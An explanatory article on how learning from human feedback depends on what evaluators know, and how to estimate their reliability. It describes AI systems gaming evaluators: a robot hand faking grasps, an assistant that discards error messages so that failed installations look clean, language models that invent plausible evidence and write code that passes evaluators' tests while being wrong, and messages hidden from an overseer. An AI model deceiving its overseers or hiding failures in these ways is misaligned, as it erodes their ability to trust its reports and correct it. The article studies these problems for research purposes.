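# Estimating how well-informed evaluators are when learning from human feedback

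## Human evaluations and what the evaluator knew

Learning from human feedback means training an AI system on people's judgements of its behaviour. A human evaluator marks some samples of that behaviour as better than others. An algorithm, the learner, infers from those marks what people want and trains the system to do more of it. Engineers use the method where they can recognise good behaviour but cannot write a formula for it. The results depend on the judgements, which depend partly on what the evaluator knew when making them. Some researchers therefore want the learner to jointly estimate how much the evaluator knew and what the evaluation implies about the behaviour.

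A 2017 case shows why the evaluator's knowledge matters. OpenAI, working with DeepMind's safety team, trained a simulated robot hand to grasp an object, using feedback from evaluators who watched videos of its attempts. The hand came to rest between the camera and the object, which looked like a grasp from that angle. Evaluators sometimes approved this pose, so the training reinforced it. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes this as a policy that tricked the evaluators, but it required no plan to deceive, because the algorithm reinforces whatever earns approval. The evaluators wanted a real grasp, but they didn't know how far the hand was from the object.

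### From a comparison to a trained system

The procedure comes from *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), which applied it to simulated robots and Atari video games. The software shows an evaluator two clips of the system's behaviour, each one to two seconds long. The evaluator picks the better clip, calls them equal, or says that they can't be compared. The evaluators were contractors, who took three to five seconds per pair on average. The learner counts a tie as half a vote for each clip and discards the pairs that the evaluator couldn't compare.

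Next the learner fits a reward model, a function that gives every moment of behaviour a score. It adds up the scores over each clip and adjusts the function until the totals predict the evaluators' choices. To do that it needs an assumption about how choices arise from values. Write G(A) for the return of behaviour A, meaning its total value by the evaluator's own standards. The Boltzmann choice model then gives the probability that the evaluator prefers A to B:

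P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(G(A) − G(B))))

The reliability parameter β sets how closely the evaluator's choices follow values. If β is 1 and a real grasp is worth 2 units more than a miss, the evaluator picks the grasp with probability 1/(1 + exp(−2)), or about 88 per cent. If β is zero, the evaluator is guessing, and if β is negative, the evaluator picks the worse clip more often than the better one.

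The learner never observes G, so it runs this calculation backwards from the evaluators' choices. If they chose one clip over another in 88 of 100 comparisons, it infers that the chosen clip is worth 2 units more. If that clip shows a hand hovering in front of a ball, the learner attributes the 2 units to the hovering. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) points out that only differences in value affect the probabilities. Adding the same amount to every return therefore leaves the probabilities unchanged, as does doubling β while halving every return. Christiano and colleagues leave β out of their formula, which amounts to setting it to 1 for everyone.

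The learner makes one allowance for error by assuming a 10 per cent chance that the evaluator answers at random, because people make some slips however obvious the right answer is. In the grasp example, this lowers the prediction from 88 per cent to about 84, and it caps the prediction for any clip at 95. The allowance is the same for every evaluator and every pair of clips, and a random answer is equally likely to favour either clip. This can represent accidental key presses, but not the robot-hand error, which always favoured the hovering hand.

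The last step trains the policy, the rule by which the system chooses its actions. A reinforcement learning algorithm tries out actions and shifts the policy towards those that the reward model scores highly. Evaluators then compare new clips from the updated policy, and the cycle repeats. This repetition matters because when Christiano and colleagues collected comparisons only at the start of training, an agent playing Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, and kept up the same volley indefinitely.

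OpenAI reports that a simulated robot learned to do a backflip this way from about 900 judgements, which took under an hour of one person's time, while the policy accumulated about 70 hours of simulated experience. The method is attractive mainly because it needs so little feedback, but this also means that a mistaken judgement shapes far more behaviour than the evaluator saw.

Developers of large language models use much the same procedure. They first train the model to imitate human-written answers. Annotators then compare pairs of answers to the same prompt, and a copy of the language model, with its output layer replaced by a single score, serves as the reward model. In the final stage, a penalty keeps the policy close to its starting point to limit how much it can exploit flaws in the scores. Liu and colleagues illustrate the data with a question about who the president of South Africa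 is. One answer is "Jacob Zuma". The other, which the annotator preferred, names Cyril Ramaphosa and adds that political positions can change. Someone who follows South African politics would choose the second answer because it is correct, and someone who does not might choose it because it sounds careful, but the dataset would contain the same mark in both cases.

*AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) describes this kind of training as a default part of many language-model pipelines and lists raters' ability to recognise good performance among its strong assumptions. Developers seldom report evidence on whether raters have this ability. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026) cites a review of the major papers, in which most methodology sections did not report how far annotators agreed with one another. Agreement figures would be useful, but they would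 not have exposed the robot hand, because everyone watched through the same camera and could have agreed perfectly. Averaging over more evaluators does not remove a systematic error like this one, because many judgements are wrong in the same direction.

### What informedness consists of

Informedness is the extent to which an evaluator had and understood the relevant facts when making a judgement. It describes a judgement more than a person, since the same engineer may be well informed when judging a bridge design and poorly informed when judging a contract. It has four components, and an evaluator can lack any one of them while having the rest.

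Evaluators first need access to the facts. A parent who comes home to a tidy living room and a sleeping child may praise the babysitter without knowing that the child spent the evening alone in front of the television. The robot-hand evaluators had the same problem. Christiano and colleagues met a milder version in their robotics tasks, whose standard scoring penalises large torques, the twisting forces at a robot's joints. A person watching a video cannot see torque, so the researchers removed the penalty. This was sensible for an experiment, but it changed the goal to fit what the evaluators could observe.

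An evaluator may also see all the facts but be unable to understand them, in which case more observations would not help. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, distinguish this problem from missing observations. In their example, an evaluator can read every line of an attempted proof of a mathematical conjecture and still be unable to say whether the proof is correct.

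Evaluators can also miss things because they lack time or attention. A teacher marking a sixtieth essay in one evening has the text and the training to judge it, but can still miss a paragraph that contradicts the conclusion. The 2017 contractors spent only a few seconds on each pair, so they had little time to reconsider. Christiano and colleagues found that people needed a while to understand what was happening in very short clips, and that longer clips of the Atari games were often easier to compare because they gave context.

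The fourth component is correct background beliefs, the general knowledge an evaluator brings to a case. A visitor from France who sees a London taxi keep to the left may report the driver for dangerous driving. The visitor saw everything, understood it and had plenty of time, but was wrong about the rule of the road. The Atari contractors were instructed to play each game for five minutes before judging it, to give them this kind of knowledge in advance.

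These precautions were not always enough. On the game Q*bert, the learner never got past the first level with human feedback, but it eventually came near the performance of ordinary reinforcement learning with synthetic feedback, which a program computed from the game's true score. Christiano and colleagues suggest that short clips of Q*bert confuse people. The comparison comes close to an experiment on informedness, since the synthetic feedback always reflected which clip had scored more. However, it is confounded because the contractors also labelled at uneven rates and did not always agree with one another.

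Informedness is distinct from honesty, though the two are easy to confuse. A parent who praises a babysitter without knowing what happened that evening can be sincere, and a well-informed critic may write a glowing review for money. Informedness is also distinct from taste, since two diners can know everything about a dish and still disagree about coriander. A verdict that would change with more information reflects ignorance, while one that would survive any amount of information reflects a preference, which the learner should respect. Much of the difficulty of the subject arises because it can be impossible to distinguish ignorance from preference using the verdict alone.

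An evaluator's confidence is also an unreliable sign of how much they know. The 2017 interface had a "can't tell" button, which contractors were told to press when a clip confused them, though they were also told to keep such answers to a minimum. Evaluators can use the button when they know they are missing something, such as when a pendulum swings off the edge of the screen, but someone who wrongly believes they have just watched a successful grasp has no reason to press it.

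### Reading an approval

A learner that records only "approved" treats every approval as fully informed. This was long the standard assumption in both theory and practice. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) notes that past analyses assumed that evaluators see the whole environment. It proves that, under certain conditions, training with evaluators who see only part of the environment is guaranteed to produce faults such as deceptive inflation, in which behaviour looks better than it is.

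A learner that also estimates how well-informed the evaluator is can work out how strongly an approval indicates a real grasp. If an evaluator who can judge depth approves 95 per cent of real grasps and 5 per cent of fake ones, an approval from that person multiplies the odds that the grasp was real by 19. If another evaluator sees only the single camera's view and approves 95 per cent of both, the same recorded approval leaves the odds unchanged.

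The second approval is still worth keeping. The evaluator approved because they thought the hand had grasped the ball, which is good evidence that people want it to grasp the ball. Lang and Forré propose using a belief model, a description of what the evaluator thinks the system did, so that the learner could credit the feedback to that behaviour instead of the actual one. In the robot-hand case, grasping would gain value and hovering would gain none. The correction can be only as accurate as the belief model. If the model underestimates what evaluators know, the learner will discount valid objections as ignorance, which may be worse than taking every evaluation at face value.

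### Giving the evaluator the facts

Paul Christiano, the first author of the 2017 paper, has approached the same weakness by asking how an overseer could get all the information the system has about the quality of its own action, a problem he calls informed oversight. If the overseer had that information before judging, the learner would have no gap to estimate.

jessicat (2016), in *Informed oversight*, a wiki entry on the forum LessWrong, states the problem compactly. A strong agent B oversees a weaker agent A. A produces an output y and receives a reward B(y), while what B really cares about is some utility U(y). The scheme works if B(y) is an efficient estimate of U(y) relative to A, which means roughly that A cannot foresee any way in which the estimate will be off. If A can foresee one, then A can earn reward by steering towards the error. Superior intelligence does not protect B, since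 A may have had thoughts on the way to y that B never had.

In one of the entry's examples, A solves a Sudoku puzzle and gives B part of the solution. B values a partial solution only if it fits some complete one. B can solve the puzzle too, but most of B's solutions do not match A's part, so B cannot tell whether that part is any good. In another example, A provides pictures of cats, some of which contain hidden messages. B wants pictures without messages but cannot detect them, so B must give all the pictures the same score, and A gains nothing by leaving the messages out.

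An obvious remedy is to show B the reasoning that led A to y. jessicat notes that B would then have to understand something about how A's mind is built, and that a more general solution would be preferable. Informing B also takes extra time for every judgement, and it can't improve judgements already in a dataset. If B remains partly uninformed for any of these reasons, the learner still has to decide how much weight to give B's judgement.

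Estimating what an evaluator knows is not enough on its own either. A learner that correctly concludes that B is blind to hidden messages will stop trusting B's scores on that point, but it will be no closer to knowing which pictures are clean. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) gives a further reason to correct errors at the source. One of its theorems shows that if an evaluator makes learnable mistakes during training, meaning mistakes with a pattern that a system could pick up, every robustly capable system ends up simulating the evaluation. Its answers match what the evaluator will endorse, even where the evaluator is wrong. Estimating informedness would require finding the same pattern, so the errors that are easiest to model may be the ones that a capable system exploits first.

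OpenAI's fix for the robot hand used both approaches in a small way. The team added thick white lines to the scene to give evaluators the depth information they lacked. But people first had to work out that this information was missing, which in 2017 they did by looking at the videos.

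## How uninformed evaluations distort what is learned

The pattern of mistaken evaluations matters more than their number. A system can sometimes learn from thousands of them without much harm, but a few dozen can also ruin its training. The effect depends on whether evaluators make the same mistakes, whether they guess more on some subjects than on others, and whether the system can learn to produce more of whatever fools them.

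### Independent and shared errors

Suppose nine people judge whether a robot hand has grasped a ball. Each is right 70 per cent of the time, and their mistakes are independent, so one person's mistake doesn't make anyone else's more likely. The majority is then right about 90 per cent of the time, or about 98 per cent with 25 people. A reward model gets a similar benefit even if only one person judges each pair of clips, because random mistakes about similar clips largely cancel out.

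Now suppose that all nine people watch through the same camera, and that its angle is misleading in 30 per cent of attempts. Each person is still right 70 per cent of the time, but all nine are wrong on the same attempts, so the majority is also right only 70 per cent of the time. Having 900 people would not improve this, and the extra evaluations would make the learner more certain of the wrong value on the misleading attempts.

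A developer who looked only at individual accuracy could not tell these two groups apart, and one who looked at agreement would favour the wrong group. Two people with independent errors agree on only 58 per cent of attempts (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3), while two who watch through the same camera agree on all of them. Most real groups fall in between, because evaluators share some sources of error, such as the interface and the few minutes allowed per item, and differ in others.

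### Guessing shrinks differences

Evaluators who lack the facts may also just guess. Guesses favour neither option, so averaging many of them makes the two options look equally good even when one is better.

Suppose that informed evaluators would prefer answer A to answer B 90 per cent of the time. With the reliability parameter β set to 1, the Boltzmann choice model translates this into a value gap of ln(0.90/0.10), or 2.20. If the evaluators instead flip a coin on 30 per cent of the comparisons, the learner observes a preference rate of

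0.7 × 0.90 + 0.3 × 0.50 = 0.78

and infers a gap of ln(0.78/0.22), or 1.27. Collecting more comparisons will pin down the 0.78 more precisely but will never bring back the 0.90. The fixed 10 per cent allowance for random answers in the 2017 procedure would recover only part of the loss, giving a gap of 1.46.

Large gaps shrink the most. A true gap of 4.4, twice the original, is estimated as 1.67. No gap, however large, can be estimated above 1.73, because with 30 per cent guessing the observed rate can't exceed 85 per cent. A learner would therefore estimate a catastrophic mistake to be only slightly worse than a serious one.

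If evaluators guess equally often on everything, the learner still learns which option in each pair is preferred. The rewards it learns are smaller, which mostly weakens training because they count for less against the penalty that keeps a language model close to its starting point. The ranking of options can change when evaluators guess more on some subjects than on others.

If fully informed, a medical chatbot's evaluators might prefer a correct dose to a wrong one 90 per cent of the time (a reward gap of 2.20) and a warm tone to a curt one 75 per cent of the time (a gap of 1.10). Anyone can judge tone, so the learner recovers the gap of 1.10. But checking a dose requires some knowledge of pharmacology. If the evaluators guess on 60 per cent of the dose comparisons, the observed preference for the correct dose falls to 66 per cent, and the inferred gap falls to 0.66. A reward model that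 adds the two qualities together will then score a warm answer with the wrong dose above a curt answer with the right one.

None of these evaluators favoured wrong doses, and most of their votes on doses were correct. But they often couldn't tell which dose was right, and the learner interpreted this uncertainty as a weak preference. The resulting error is in the ratio between dose and tone, so multiplying every gap by the same factor would not correct it. A correction would require information about where the evaluators were guessing.

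### Training towards what looks good

The calculations so far treat the behaviour as fixed, but training changes it, so evaluators' accuracy before training is a poor guide to their accuracy afterwards. Suppose that 20 of a robot's first 1,000 attempts at grasping only look like grasps, and that evaluators misjudge those 20 and get the rest right, making them 98 per cent accurate. If faking a grasp is easier than making one, training will move the policy towards the fakes, and the same evaluators may soon be wrong about most of the attempts they see.

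*Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) gives an example from language models. Reward hacking means scoring well on a stand-in measure while doing worse on the goal behind it. Evaluators have to check the references to tell an answer that is sourced from one that only looks sourced, and developers leave out this laborious step when they collect preferences.

Lang and colleagues give this effect a mathematical form. Write s for everything that happens during a course of behaviour and O(s) for what the evaluator sees of it. On seeing O(s), the evaluator forms a belief B, which assigns a probability to each course of events s′ that might have occurred. The evaluator then compares behaviours according to the Boltzmann choice model, but using the return they expect under B, since they don't know the actual return. A learner that assumes the evaluator saw everything will attribute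 this expected return to what really happened. With enough comparisons it arrives, up to an added constant, at what Lang and colleagues call the observation return function:

G_obs(s) = the sum over all s′ of B(s′ | O(s)) × G(s′)

If a grasp is worth 2 and a miss is worth 0, and people who see the hovering hand are 95 per cent sure it is a grasp, then hovering has a G_obs of 1.9 but a true return, G, of 0. Training optimizes for the highest average G_obs, written J_obs, but the evaluator would want the policy with the highest average G, written J.

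The overestimation error of a course of behaviour is the amount by which G_obs exceeds G, or zero if it doesn't. The underestimation error is the amount by which G exceeds G_obs, or zero. Lang and colleagues use the averages of these errors to define two faults, each relative to some reference policy:

- **Deceptive inflation:** the policy has a higher average overestimation error than the reference policy and also a higher J_obs. It looks better, and the evaluator overrates it more.
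- **Overjustification:** the policy has a lower average underestimation error than the reference policy but also a lower J. It corrects the evaluator's low opinion at the expense of the work itself.

They illustrate overjustification with a PhD student who meets an advisor for one hour a week. The student could cover last week's work in 15 minutes and spend the rest of the hour discussing what to do next. If the student instead spends the full hour on last week's work, the advisor is better informed about it, but the project suffers because they have no time left to plan.

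Theorem 4.5 in their paper takes the truly best policy as its reference. Suppose that this policy does not maximise J_obs, and that training finds a policy that maximises J_obs but not J. The trained policy must then show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. The reason is a matter of subtraction. For any policy,

J_obs − J = average overestimation error − average underestimation error

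The trained policy has a higher J_obs and a lower J than the best policy, so its left side is larger. Its right side must then be larger too, which requires more overestimation or less underestimation. More overestimation together with the higher J_obs is deceptive inflation, and less underestimation together with the lower J is overjustification.

The theorem assumes that the same events always produce the same observations. The surrounding theory also assumes unlimited comparisons and an evaluator who calculates expected returns and chooses by the Boltzmann model. Lang and colleagues accept that real people don't do this, but they consider the assumption generous and expect practical problems to be at least as bad. The same faults arise in direct preference optimisation, which trains the policy on comparisons without a separate reward model.

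The result is narrower than the word "deceptive" might suggest. As with the robot hand, the system need not plan to deceive anyone, and the result does not quantify the loss. It also compares the trained policy with the best possible one, so it does not imply that training made the system more misleading than it was at the start. The problem disappears in one unrealistic case, where the evaluator knows exactly which policy is running and reasons perfectly about its consequences. J_obs then equals J, and the evaluator could give correct feedback without watching at all.

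### Two installation examples

Lang and colleagues give an example in which an AI assistant installs software and the evaluator reads only the log. The assistant first installs a graphics driver, which is worth 1. It can then stop or try to install CUDA, Nvidia's software for running general computations on graphics cards. CUDA is worth a further 10 if the installation succeeds and −5 if it fails. The assistant can also attempt the installation with an instruction that discards error messages, so that a success still appears in the log but a failure leaves no trace. A concealed failure is worth −5 − r, where r measures how much the evaluator dislikes concealment.

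Concealment makes a difference only when the installation fails. A failure that appears in the log gives a total of 1 − 5 = −4, and the evaluator values it at exactly that. If the assistant discards the error, the log shows a driver installation and nothing more, just as it would if the assistant had stopped. Let h be the evaluator's scepticism, the probability they assign to a concealed failure when they see such a log. The return they expect is

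(1 − h) × 1 + h × (−4 − r) = 1 − h(5 + r)

Concealing the failure looks better than showing it when 1 − h(5 + r) is greater than −4, which simplifies to

h < 5/(5 + r)

If r is 1, the threshold is 5/6, so the assistant will learn to discard errors unless an evaluator who sees a quiet log is more than 83 per cent sure that it hides a failure. If r is 5, the threshold falls to 50 per cent, because an evaluator who hates concealment will mark down a quiet log on weaker suspicion. The chance that the installation succeeds doesn't appear in the formula, since the two ways of attempting it give equal returns when it succeeds.

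That chance does affect whether the assistant should try, because an open attempt is better than stopping only if it succeeds more than a third of the time. The table uses r = 1 and compares an easy installation judged by a moderately sceptical evaluator with a hard one judged by a very sceptical evaluator.

| After installing the driver, the assistant | Easy (50% chance of success, h = 0.5): true value | Easy: apparent value | Hard (10% chance of success, h = 0.9): true value | Hard: apparent value |
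|---|---|---|---|---|
| stops | 1 | −2 | 1 | −4.4 |
| tries CUDA and logs errors | 3.5 | 3.5 | −2.5 | −2.5 |
| tries CUDA and discards errors | 3 | 4.5 | −3.4 | −2.86 |

In the easy case, training favours the policy of discarding errors because it has the highest apparent value. The evaluator overrates this policy by 1.5 on average, so this is deceptive inflation. The true loss is only half a unit, so an evaluator can overrate a policy by considerably more than the value lost by using it.

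The hard case goes wrong in the other direction. The assistant should stop after the driver, but a very sceptical evaluator suspects that the quiet log hides something. Training therefore favours an open attempt that will probably fail, because the visible failure proves that the assistant hid nothing. This overjustification loses 3.5 units. A less suspicious evaluator would not help, because the assistant learns to attempt the installation either way, with concealment below the 83 per cent threshold and openly above it. As long as the installation has some chance of working but less than one in three, no level of scepticism leads ordinary training to the right policy.

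The verbose-logging example concerns Python and NumPy, a library for numerical work. By default the log records only NumPy errors, so a successful installation is silent and looks the same as no attempt. The assistant can add a setting that prints a long confirmation, which the evaluator dislikes reading. Suppose that the installation works half the time and the long log lowers the reward by 1. If the evaluator thinks there is more than a 30 per cent chance that silence means success, the assistant learns to skip installing NumPy and get credit anyway. Below 30 per cent, it learns to print the long log. It does not learn the quiet installation that the evaluator wants in either case.

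Lang and colleagues checked these thresholds by training on the choices of a simulated evaluator. The switch in the CUDA example came exactly where the formula predicted, and the NumPy results matched in all but four settings. These results confirm the algebra but are not evidence about how people behave. A learner that modelled the evaluator's beliefs could avoid some of these failures.

An evaluator's ignorance can lead to a worse result even when the learned behaviour is no worse than it looks. In another example, an excellent option and a disastrous one look identical, so the evaluator rates both low. Training then selects a mediocre option, which is slightly better than it appears, instead of the excellent one.

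### People short of time

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) looked for the same effect in human evaluators. They asked whether reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) makes a language model more convincing without making it more correct. They measured how often each model's outputs were correct, and how often people with limited time believed they were, before and after this training.

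The first task was reading comprehension. The model had to choose between two possible answers to a question about a long passage and argue for its choice. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, or word fragments, which takes most people well over ten minutes to read. The researchers hired 35 evaluators through the freelancing site Upwork, all experienced readers, including teachers, writers and editors. The evaluators had access to the passage and three minutes to decide which answer was correct. Earlier evaluators without a time limit had already established the right answers.

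Wen and colleagues trained two versions of the reading model. One learned from a task-specific reward model, which they fitted to earlier human judgements of arguments about such passages. The other learned from a general reward model, fitted to votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare two chatbots' outputs.

The second task was programming. Ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to decide whether a program solved a problem, and they could run it on their own test cases. In a pilot study, evaluators had written an average of 2.4 simple tests per program. The researchers imitated this by rewarding the model during training for any program that passed the two easiest tests in the dataset. This crude reward had a correlation of 0.59 with human verdicts, almost as high as the 0.63 correlation between different people's verdicts.

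Each comparison used 250 questions, and the evaluators did not know which model had produced each output. Approval rose in all three settings, while correctness fell or barely improved. For the general reward model, *The Policy Cliff* (2025), a theoretical paper on sudden jumps in trained behaviour, reports a 1.8-point drop in correctness.

| Setting | Rise in approval (points) | Evaluators' error rate, before and after training | Wrong outputs that evaluators accepted, before and after |
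|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, general reward model | 9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Reading, task-specific reward model | 6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programming | 14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Before training, the readers were only slightly better than chance, which resembles the guessing that shrinks value gaps. After training with the task-specific reward model, their error rate was 58.5 per cent, which is worse than chance. A learner that treated those verdicts as a noisy measure of correctness would tend to favour wrong answers, and collecting more verdicts would strengthen that tendency.

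The readers used their full three minutes in both conditions, and the programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's outputs (558 seconds against 540), so the evaluators had not become lazier. Error rates rose for between 71 and 90 per cent of individuals, depending on the setting, which is too many for a few gullible people to account for the result. When Wen and colleagues trained models on actual correctness instead, correctness improved and the models' wrong outputs misled people far less often. The imperfect reward, rather than reinforcement learning itself, seems to have caused the problem.

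The evaluators' written comments help explain their mistakes. Both versions of the reading model invented evidence, but the untrained one often invented irrelevant evidence, or began by defending one answer and ended by defending the other. The trained model made up plausible statistics and kept its argument consistent. In programming, the untrained model's wrong programs usually failed the first test an evaluator wrote, whereas the trained model's could pass all of an evaluator's three to five tests. The trained model's programs were also harder to read, with fewer separate functions and more tangled logic, so evaluators relied more on their tests. In one example, the trained model's program passed every test its evaluator wrote but only 26.8 per cent of the dataset's own tests. The untrained model's program for the same problem was recognised as wrong, although it passed 58.3 per cent of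 the dataset's tests.

Readers also became more likely to say they were completely sure of a wrong answer. Wen and colleagues advise caution with the confidence figures because their payment scheme discouraged people from saying they were unsure.

They also tried to detect the wrong programs with a probe, a small classifier that reads a network's internal activity. A similar probe had been almost perfect at catching a model that other researchers deliberately trained to write faulty code. On the new model, the probe did little better than chance.

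Wen and colleagues gave everyone working on a task the same time limit and did not compare more and less capable evaluators. Their results show that training can make outputs harder for a given group of people to judge, but not how much an extra ten minutes or a better evaluator would have helped, a gap that matters for estimating informedness.

### The challenge to the experiment

The study mattered largely because it claimed to use a standard training procedure, whereas earlier experiments had deliberately provoked misleading behaviour. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) dispute that claim in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* Their first run, intended as a basis for further work, reproduced the study's pattern of rising reward and slightly falling accuracy in reading comprehension. But about 98 per cent of their trained model's answers were the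 same letter, whatever the question. The published model had already favoured B in 88.5 per cent of cases before reinforcement learning began.

They found that the code cut each passage to 482 tokens, roughly a tenth of the average length. They used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to check the shortened passages, and it judged that 86 to 88 per cent no longer contained enough information to settle the question. The reward models did not receive the passage. When a model usually can't find the right answer and the reward model can't check it, the model can raise its score mainly by producing answers that sound right.

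Chandna and colleagues then repeated the training with the general reward model. They gave the full passage to both models, switched from Llama 2 to Llama 3.1, which accepts much longer texts, and had the model write out its reasoning before answering. Accuracy rose from 49 per cent to 72 per cent. In the original experiment, it had gone from about 52 per cent to about 50.

The corrected run changed several things at once, so they ran another test with the new model and prompts but with the passage left out again. Accuracy stayed close to chance, which suggests that access to the passage accounted for most of the improvement. But the original pattern of rising reward and falling accuracy did not return, so the change of model or prompts had been enough to remove it. This is hard to reconcile with their statement that the missing information was entirely responsible for the pattern. Their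 definition of reward hacking is also strict, since it excludes a model that becomes more persuasive while its accuracy stays flat.

The challenge covers only part of the original study. Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human evaluations, retrain with the task-specific reward model or rerun the programming experiment. They found that the study's code cut off about a third of the programming problems and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged the dense style that confused evaluators. In the forum version of their critique, *Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, they say they would be somewhat surprised if these limits explained most of the programming result.

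The same version contains a reply from the original researchers, who say they withheld the passage from the reward model on purpose. They argue that people with little time can't check a long article either, and that many companies with less computing power than the largest laboratories also cut off long texts during training. They now describe the experiment as a model organism, a system that researchers build to exhibit a fault so they can study it. Chandna and colleagues object that the paper never mentioned the choice to withhold the passage. They add that the judges in the earlier work it drew on had other help, such as a tool that verified quotations.

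The critics have the stronger argument about what counts as standard. A reward model with no access to the passage is much less informed than a person who has three minutes to search it, and the paper's readers could not have known about the difference. The human measurements still describe these particular models, whose wrong outputs fooled people more often after training, but they are weak evidence of how often ordinary training has that effect. For the reading task, the corrected run also supports the more general point about information, since the learner became more accurate when its reward model had access to the passage but not when it didn't.

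Chandna and colleagues accept that training on human approval creates an incentive to mislead. They say this has already happened in commercial products, though with ratings from users rather than paid annotators. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2025) had earlier studied that version of the problem by training language models on feedback from simulated users. They argue that a system rewarded for a user's thumbs-up has an incentive to manipulate the users who are vulnerable to it. An annotator's mistakes affect everyone who later uses the system, but a system trained on users' own ratings could learn to treat the most easily misled users differently from everyone else.

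## Estimating how reliable each evaluator is

A learner can allow for uninformed evaluations by estimating how reliable each evaluator is and weighting their judgements accordingly. This needs only a record of who made each judgement, but common training methods don't use one. In *Active Teacher Selection for Reward Learning*, Freedman, Svegliato and colleagues (2023) point to three prominent language-model projects that treated all their feedback as coming from one person, even though annotators and researchers disagreed 23 to 37 per cent of the time.

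If a developer has anchor items, whose correct evaluation is already known, it can measure each evaluator's reliability by counting their mistakes on those items. Usually there are few such items or none, so the learner has to estimate both the right answers and the evaluators' reliability from the same judgements.

### Error rates without an answer key

Dawid and Skene described a way to do this in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (1979). They were working on patient records, where several clinicians may answer the same question differently and nobody knows the true answer. With the true answers, one could count each clinician's errors. With the error rates, one could weigh the clinicians' answers and work out which was probably true. Their method starts with a rough guess and alternates between the two calculations:

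1. Take the most common answer to each question as provisionally true.
2. Estimate each observer's error rates by comparing their answers with the provisional ones.
3. Use those error rates to calculate how probable each possible answer is for every question.
4. Return to step 2 with these probabilities, and continue until the estimates stop changing.

Suppose that three evaluators judge whether a robot hand has grasped a ball, and that real and fake grasps are equally common. The current estimates are that Ana is right 90 per cent of the time and that Ben and Chloe are each right 60 per cent of the time. Ana calls one attempt a fake, and the other two call it real. The odds that it is real are

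(0.1/0.9) × (0.6/0.4) × (0.6/0.4) = 0.25

which is a probability of 20 per cent, so Ana prevails despite being outvoted. When the method next updates the error rates, it credits Ana with 0.8 of a correct answer for this attempt and credits Ben and Chloe with 0.2 each.

The full method estimates separate error rates for each true answer. This matters for an evaluator who approves nearly everything, and so is right about almost every real grasp and wrong about almost every fake. These rates would show that their approval carries almost no information, whereas a single accuracy figure would depend on how many of the grasps they saw were fake.

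### Estimating β from comparisons

When evaluators compare two items, the reliability parameter β does the work of the error rates. Freedman and colleagues give a formula for estimating it. Let P be the proportion of comparisons in which an evaluator chooses the worse of two items. The Boltzmann choice model implies that

P = 1 / (1 + exp(β × gap))

where the gap is the difference in value between the items. Rearranging gives their estimate, written β-hat:

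β-hat = ln(1/P − 1) = β × gap

An evaluator who chooses the worse item 10 per cent of the time has a β-hat of ln 9, or 2.20. At 40 per cent, β-hat is ln 1.5, or 0.41. It is zero at 50 per cent and −2.20 at 90 per cent.

The formula gives β multiplied by the gap, so we need to know the gap to find β. If the gap is 2, the first two evaluators have βs of 1.10 and 0.20. If it is 0.5, their βs are 4.39 and 0.81. Either way, the first evaluator's β is 5.4 times the second's, so we can compare the two without knowing the gap. This comparison works only if both judged the same pair, because someone who is given harder pairs will make more mistakes and look less reliable than they are.

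The unknown scale can cause errors in practice. In a case study on vaccine trials, Freedman and colleagues treat three kinds of COVID-19 test as the evaluators. They give a symptom survey a β of 0.36, an antigen test 1.32 and a laboratory PCR test 2.54. If two patients' values differ by 1, these tests would pick the healthier patient 59, 79 and 93 per cent of the time. But the case study values having no symptoms at 8 and having a fever at 0.5, and with that gap of 7.5, even the survey would be right 94 per cent of the time. Freedman and colleagues appear not to have divided the βs by this gap, which preserves the ranking of the tests but makes all of them too accurate.

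Small samples are another source of error. An evaluator who makes 2 mistakes in 20 comparisons gets a β-hat of 2.20. One more mistake would lower it to 1.73, one fewer would raise it to 2.94, and a perfect record would make it infinite. Freedman and colleagues tested the formula on two simulated evaluators with βs of 0.01 and 1, rescaling the estimates so that the larger was always 1. Over 100 simulations of 1,000 steps each, the mean squared error was 0.061, or a typical error of about 0.25. They describe the estimates as accurate. Estimates with this much error can distinguish a guesser from a competent evaluator, but would often rank two competent evaluators incorrectly.

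### Fitting values and reliability together

The formula also requires the learner to know which item is worse, which is usually what it is trying to find out. Shejole, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Finding the Signal in the Spam*, avoid this by fitting every item's value and every evaluator's β together. They look for the combination that makes the observed choices most probable. Because each β multiplies the values, no simple formula gives both at once, so their algorithm alternates between them much as Dawid and Skene's does:

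1. **Start with everyone equal.** Every item begins with a value of zero and every evaluator with a β of 0.8.
2. **Weight the comparisons.** The algorithm multiplies the evaluator's current β by the current gap to get a number η, and gives the comparison the weight κ = tanh(η/2)/(2η). This is 0.25 for a toss-up and falls as the outcome becomes more predictable. The weights replace the logistic curve with a quadratic one, which is easier to maximise.
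3. **Update the values.** With the βs held fixed, the values are the solution to a set of linear equations. Each comparison counts in proportion to β²κ, so an evaluator with a β of 0.2 has far less influence than one with a β of 1. If β is negative, a vote for one item counts in favour of the other.
4. **Update the βs.** With the values held fixed, let d be the value of the chosen item minus the value of the rejected one. Each evaluator's new β is the sum of d over all their comparisons, divided by twice the sum of κd².
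5. **Reset the scale.** The algorithm shifts the values so that they average zero, stretches or shrinks them to a standard spread, and adjusts the βs to compensate. It then returns to step 2 and stops when the fit barely improves.

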